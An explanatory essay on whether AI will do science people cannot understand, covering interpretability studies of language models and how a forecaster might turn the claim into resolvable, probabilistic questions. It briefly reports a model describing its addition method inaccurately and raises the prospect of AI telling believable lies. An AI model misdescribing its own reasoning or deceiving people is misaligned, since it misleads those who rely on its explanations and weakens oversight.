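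So the Riemann proof was incomprehensible in practice when it appeared, and to a lesser degree it still was two weeks later. This supports the mild claim but is almost no evidence for the strong one, because specialists often need months or years to absorb a long human proof. There may also be an entirely human proof of the theorem. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, spent almost 12 years on a 900-page draft without using AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If it holds up, people will have an explanation of why the hypothesis is true even if they never understand Claude's.

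### Inside a language model

Understanding a proof doesn't require understanding how its discoverer found it. Students learn Newton's mathematics without knowing what went on in his brain. Interpretability researchers study the process of discovery in machines by trying to explain how a network's internal activity produces its answers.

Researchers have explained some very small networks almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. It converted each number to angles, combined them with trigonometric formulas and read the answer from the result. This is nothing like the method taught in schools, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. An unfamiliar method can therefore be understandable once someone has identified it.

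Large language models are much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is much less capable than the 2026 systems. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable copy made of "features", each of which tends to be active for a recognisable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer.

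In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This is better evidence than finding a weighted sum that matches a concept, because it shows that the features affected the answer.

Another example was the sum 36 + 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. But when someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the usual method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. Anyone who relies on a machine's own explanations can expect some of them to misdescribe how it reached its answer.

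Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, it revealed only part of what had happened. The prompts were also short, whereas Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for about six weeks. Better tools may explain the remaining three quarters of cases, and nothing in the study suggests that they are beyond human understanding in principle. But the study does show that the people who build a language model can be unable to explain most of its answers, including easy ones that any adult could produce, so the mild claim is true even of machines that were not yet superhuman.

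### Why games and proofs are favourable cases

In all these cases, people could easily check whether the machine was right. A game of chess ends with a result, and the rules don't change between games. A program such as Lean can check a proof that nobody understands. People who tried to learn from the machine could also be confident that what they learned was worth knowing.

Most important questions can't be settled by a game score or a mathematical proof. Hindustan Times points out that in medicine and materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain. Doctors can test a treatment without understanding it, but this takes time. If an AI system proposed a drug that raised the recovery rate from 50 to 55 per cent, a trial would need about 3,100 patients to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. If a government asked the system how to prevent a war, nobody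 could test the answer in a trial. In such cases people have to judge the advice by its reasons, so failing to understand it does much more harm than in mathematics.

Researchers also knew the aims of these systems. AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for winning, and nothing in that training would have made it show the grandmasters misleading examples. A more general system might tell the believable lies that Yampolskiy warned of, and the chess experiment did not test how well people would detect them.

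The game programs were superhuman at one task each. A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero already knew the rules, the aim and most of the relevant concepts, and had to learn only the rest. Someone who studied a system that surpassed people at nearly everything might have far more to learn at once, while the system kept producing new results. A few successes with narrow systems therefore show that people can learn something from a machine that surpasses them, but give little idea of how much of a superintelligence's work people could understand.

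## How a forecaster should handle such a claim

Suppose someone tells a forecaster, "By 2035 AI will do science that no human can understand." To help a research funder who must decide now whether to train people to interpret AI's results, she has to turn the claim into questions that somebody can settle in 2035 and give probabilities for the answers. Just agreeing, disagreeing or replying that nobody can know would not help the funder decide.

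### Deciding what the claim means

The forecaster should take "no human can understand" to mean incomprehensible in practice, and set a time limit for understanding. Nobody could confirm by 2035 that something is incomprehensible in principle, because someone might understand it in 2036. Without a time limit, the claim has arguably come true already, since nobody fully understood the Riemann proof on the day its author released it. A one-year limit gives experts time to study a result and is short enough to matter to people who want to use it.

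The phrase "do science" doesn't specify how much science. One baffling result among thousands would be a curiosity, but if people couldn't follow most new results, they would need different universities, journals and safety rules. The forecaster should ask whoever made the claim how much they mean. They might mean, for example, that AI will lead most research and that experts won't be able to explain a large part of it.

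She can then estimate the chance that AI leads most discoveries and the chance that, if it does, experts fail to explain a fair sample of them, and multiply the two. Estimating these separately is useful because each calls for different evidence. Trends in AI's abilities help predict whether it will lead research, while the experience of chess players and mathematicians helps predict whether people will understand the results.

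A forecaster can split each part again. Between May 2022 and October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interviewed 24 people to build "conditional trees", which break a distant question about AI into questions about nearer events that would change the answer.

### Resolution criteria and a judging panel

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser notes that almost any vague forecast can become precise if a human judge agrees to rule on it later, though this is often too expensive. The 2035 claim needs judges because no instrument measures understanding. The rules might be:

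1. In January 2034, a panel of 15 scientists draws 100 results at random from those that a fixed list of journals published in 2033.
2. AI led a result if an AI system proposed the central idea and chose the decisive test or proof. AI leads most discoveries if it led more than 50 of the 100.
3. If it did, the panel draws 40 of the AI-led results. Anyone in the world may try to explain them until the end of 2034, using any tools, and there is a prize for each.
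4. A result counts as explained if at least one person, working without AI during the test, correctly answers "what if" questions about it.
5. The claim is true if at least 10 of the 40 results remain unexplained.

The prize is there because a failure to explain a result means little if nobody tried. The threshold is ten because, if a single unexplained result were enough, the claim would come true 55 per cent of the time even if people could explain 98 per cent of AI's results (1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55).

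The fourth rule is the weakest, because the panel must know the right answers to its own questions. It can get some of them by running experiments, but for a theory that only an AI system has mastered, it might have to rely on that system's answers. The panel also needs permission to replace the journals, because they may not survive until 2033 in their present form. Muehlhauser found that organisations sometimes stop collecting the statistics a long-range forecast relies on.

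Precise rules can also make a question trivial. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters gave this a 96 per cent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The panel's test is closer than an exam to what people care about, but it is still a substitute. A forecaster who thinks the panel will be too lenient should lower her probability that it finds the claim true, and say why.

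### Choosing reference classes that fit badly

No set of past cases closely resembles AI-led science in 2033, so the forecaster should use several and write down what is wrong with each.

| Reference class | What it suggests | Why it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Results from superhuman programs in games and mathematics | People explain many results within months, but not all | Narrow fields in which it is easy to check that the machine is right |
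| Long proofs by human mathematicians | Specialists usually absorb them, sometimes after years | The author is a person who can answer questions, and few such proofs appear at once |
| Past claims that people would never understand something | Several famous ones failed | People remember the failures, and the claims rarely had a deadline |
| Technology forecasts of ten years or more | About a third come true near the predicted date | Most are about machines, not about what people can learn |

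This difficulty is common and varies in severity. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but forecasters could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The choice among such classes hardly matters if they give similar frequencies, but if the frequencies are very different, past cases won't settle the question.

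She should also ask which way each mismatch biases her forecast. People explained the Riemann proof quickly partly because it was famous and hundreds of experts dropped other work to study it. Experts can't do that for thousands of results a year. The cases from games and mathematics therefore probably make AI-led science look easier to understand than it will be, so she should give failure a higher probability than she would based on those cases alone.

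### Combining models of progress

Whether AI leads most discoveries in 2033 depends on how fast it improves. The forecaster might consider three models, in which the recent trend continues, progress slows down, or AI speeds up its own development. She doesn't have to choose one. Suppose she gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and thinks the chance that AI leads most discoveries is 0.4 if the trend continues, 0.1 if progress slows and 0.8 if it accelerates. Her forecast is then

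0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.39.

People will dispute the weights. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports two views of why forecasters have kept underestimating AI. Some experts regard the misses as one large error, since all AI's abilities improve together, and expect progress to fall back towards the usual pace. Others suspect that, for AI, starting from past frequencies works worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the regular gains from building larger systems. Someone who holds the second view might swap the weights on slowdown and acceleration. This would raise the forecast from 0.39 to 0.46, a change that matters but is smaller than the heated dispute might suggest.

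The speed of progress also affects whether people can keep up. The forecaster might fill in the rest of the calculation like this:

| Model | Weight | Chance that AI leads most discoveries | Chance that experts then fail to explain the sample | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Slowdown | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Acceleration | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.096 |
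| All three | 1.0 | 0.39 | | 0.159 |

Her probability for the whole claim is about 0.16. If AI does come to lead most discoveries, that is evidence of acceleration, so the weight on acceleration should rise from 0.2 to 0.41. This raises the overall chance of failure, because people are least likely to understand AI's science in the futures where AI does the most of it. Averaging the chances of failure with the original weights gives 0.30, and multiplying that by 0.39 gives 0.12, which is too low.

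A plain weighted average is right here because the forecaster assumes that exactly one of the models is true. Combining different people's opinions is less straightforward. If one person puts a risk at 10 per cent and another at one in a million, the plain average is 5 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of their product, gives about 0.03 per cent, roughly 150 times less. One participant in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an online discussion of an essay on this problem, thought there were fairly sound reasons to prefer the geometric mean of odds but also a reasonable case for the plain average.

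### Reporting the spread, and the chance that every model is wrong

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that an average can hide what matters most. Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6 per cent, but preferred to show the whole distribution because "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

The forecaster's 0.39 is a weighted average of three probabilities: 0.1 if AI progress slows, 0.4 if the trend continues and 0.8 if progress accelerates. She can expect to learn which is closest, so her forecast may change, unlike that of a gambler who knows that a wheel stops on red 39 per cent of the time and will still say 0.39 after watching it for a year. Suppose that the pace of AI progress observed by the end of 2028 had a probability of 0.7 under acceleration, 0.2 if the trend continued and 0.02 under slowdown. By Bayes' rule, the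 weight on acceleration rises to 0.57 and her forecast to 0.62. A funder who can wait two years needs to know that the forecast may move that far, so the forecaster should report the three probabilities along with their average.

She should also reserve some probability for all the models being wrong. A war might stop the manufacture of advanced chips, or scientists might stop publishing. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, so a forecast that allows for this must be a guess. The reserved probability is a guess, as they say, but the forecaster can show how much it changes the forecast. If she reserves 0.2 and treats it like the chance of an upsetting discovery, the chance that AI leads most discoveries lies between 0.31 and 0.51, and the chance that the whole claim is true lies between 0.13 and 0.33.

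### Whether to state a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about a different forecast, the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can use past cases, as car insurers do. She can use a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can calculate what size would ruin the world's harvests. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement. There are no similar cases and no reliable theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In FRI's 2022 tournament, after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

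They also argue that a good record can't show who is right about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably detect her worse Brier score, because the score squares each error, and an error of less than 0.01 becomes tiny when squared.

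That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events rarer than one in a hundred. But Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that a good record on a thousand rare floods and bankruptcies wouldn't show that someone could estimate the risk of extinction from AI.

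In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and that they claim restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. She asked how large the increase would be. She also cited an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases such as "almost certainly" very differently.

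One of her examples supports her case in a way she didn't intend. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain AI-assisted cyberattack at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Readers can find the mistake only because the beliefs are stated as numbers rather than as "very unlikely" and "more worried".

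Decisions imply probabilities, though often only loosely. Suppose that training people to interpret AI's results would cost the funder £10 million, and would save £50 million only if the 2035 claim came true. Paying makes sense only if the probability is above 0.2, so a funder who declines is acting as if it were lower, even if he has never thought of a number. But if he also cares about jobs or prestige, nobody can work out his probability from his decision.

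Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they don't object to academics making forecasts or companies using them. They object to governments limiting people's freedom based on an estimate that reasonable people can reject, and Hickman doesn't really answer that objection. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a belief that reasonable people can reject. It helps to ask what the estimate is for. A funder spending his own money can use a rough one, while a minister who wants to ban something owes the public the reasons behind it.

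The claim about 2035 is also an easier case than extinction. Its probability isn't tiny, a panel will score it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which would include AI leading most research. The chance that experts then fail to explain the results is closer to the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, because it rests on judgement and four poor reference classes. The forecaster's range for the whole claim, 0.13 to 0.33, includes the funder's threshold of 0.2, so he can't decide what to do from her number alone.

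### Choosing actions that do tolerably well

Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed a method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a study for the RAND Corporation. They define *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the possible values of key quantities are, or how to value the outcomes. They look for *robust* actions to take today, meaning ones that would do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than trying to predict what the future will bring. A computer generates anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches them for cases in which a favoured policy fails. People then revise the policy and test it again.

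The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the gap between how well a policy does in a scenario and how well the best available policy would have done. Suppose a government must decide how hospitals and engineers may use AI results that nobody can explain. It could let them use such results freely, demand a human explanation first, or allow free use but demand explanations in any field where more than a fifth of a yearly sample has gone unexplained. Invented scores out of 100 show how the comparison works:

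| Policy | Slowdown | Trend continues | Acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 95 | 75 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanation first | 50 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Free use with a trigger | 80 | 65 | 50 | 15 |

The policy with a trigger scores within 15 points of the best policy in every column, though it is never the best itself. With the forecaster's weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, free use has the highest average score, 68 against 66.5. A government that trusted those weights completely would choose free use and do very badly if progress accelerated.

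Robust policies often adapt, as this one does. Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic growth and the environment, and found that no fixed policy was robust. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the kind of rule that did better, a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts going but limits their cost.

The method still relies partly on judgments about probability. If the government left acceleration out of the table, free use would have no regret, so choosing the scenarios partly takes the place of weighting them. But the method makes the argument about probabilities easier. If the weight on slowdown stays at 0.3, the policy with a trigger has the higher average whenever the probability of acceleration is above 0.23, so ministers who can't agree whether that probability is 0.3 or 0.6 can still agree on the policy.

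Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the policies should also help if the risk is high. The trigger is one way to meet both conditions.

### Naming the signs in advance

An adaptive policy depends on signs that show when to change it. Vinge looked for such signs in 1998 by comparing scenarios, including one in which superhuman machines never arrive. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the rule that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under this rule, making computers a thousand times as powerful would always add the same amount of effectiveness, however powerful they already were.

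He noticed that a run of disasters with large computer systems, though an obvious sign, was a poor one because some disasters would happen in either future. He preferred to watch whether very large programs became more like living things. If engineers went on specifying every step, he would bet on the slowdown. He also expected that, if a singularity was coming, the most effective research organisations would no longer be severely short of scientists.

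By his reasoning, a sign is useful if it is much more likely under one model than under another. For the 2035 claim, a rise in the number of AI-written papers is a weak sign, because it would happen whether or not people understood them. The time a second team takes to explain a new result is a better sign, especially when divided by the time AI took to produce it. If that ratio is steady, people are keeping up, while a ratio that doubles every year suggests that a backlog is forming. The forecaster should name the signs and thresholds before the data arrive, or she may be tempted to choose the ones that suit her forecast.

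### Asking an AI forecaster

The forecaster could also ask an AI forecasting system. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one built by the company FutureSearch for the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7 per cent. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

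Such systems have done well on short-range questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The test mixes questions about published data with questions from prediction markets. The economist Tim Harford gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the public, on a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

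Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone, though they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but FRI itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The market questions are also a problem because forecasters could see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters and the machines, had clearly beaten the price they were shown.

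A forecaster judging the 2035 claim has no well-informed price to copy and no record to rely on. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Alexander adds that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them, about a year before he wrote. He also says that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. According to FRI's researchers, telling a system to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the system then raises every estimate about AI without working out what would follow from that progress.

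Reading the reasons for a forecast can reveal problems that the number alone does not show. FutureSearch called halving colds by 2040 an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so it is unclear whether its 7 per cent covers all futures or only those in which AI does not accelerate medical research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written for the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who has worked with one of these systems, argues more broadly that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood, neither of which they can learn from a bare probability.

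*The near term potential of AI forecasting*, by someone at FutureSearch, accepts that a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to difficult and unfamiliar ones. It proposes that AI systems spend much of their effort on making forecasts checkable. They would trace each claim to its source, state their assumptions, show where they had looked for contrary evidence without finding any, and let other systems attack the conclusion. This would help in checking the facts, but it wouldn't guarantee that the stated reasons produced the forecast, since language models sometimes misdescribe how they reached an answer.

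A forecaster who can't follow a system's reasoning can still test its forecasts for consistency. She can ask the system separately for the chance that AI leads most discoveries, the chance that experts fail to explain them if it does, and the chance of both. If the answers are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.35, they are inconsistent, because the last should be 0.2. She can also reword the question, or change one fact and see whether the forecast moves in a sensible direction. These tests can show that a system is unreliable, but not that its forecasts are accurate.

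Suppose it passes and gives the 2035 claim a probability of 0.6 for reasons she can't follow. If she treats that forecast as one more source and gives it a weight of 0.3, her own forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.29. That is above the funder's threshold of 0.2, so he would spend £10 million because of an argument that nobody involved understood. People accept forecasts they can't follow from a weather model, which they have scored on thousands of days, but no AI system has been around long enough for anyone to score its nine-year forecasts. The funder would do better to pay for a one-year trial of the training, which he could stop, and then ask the forecaster again.
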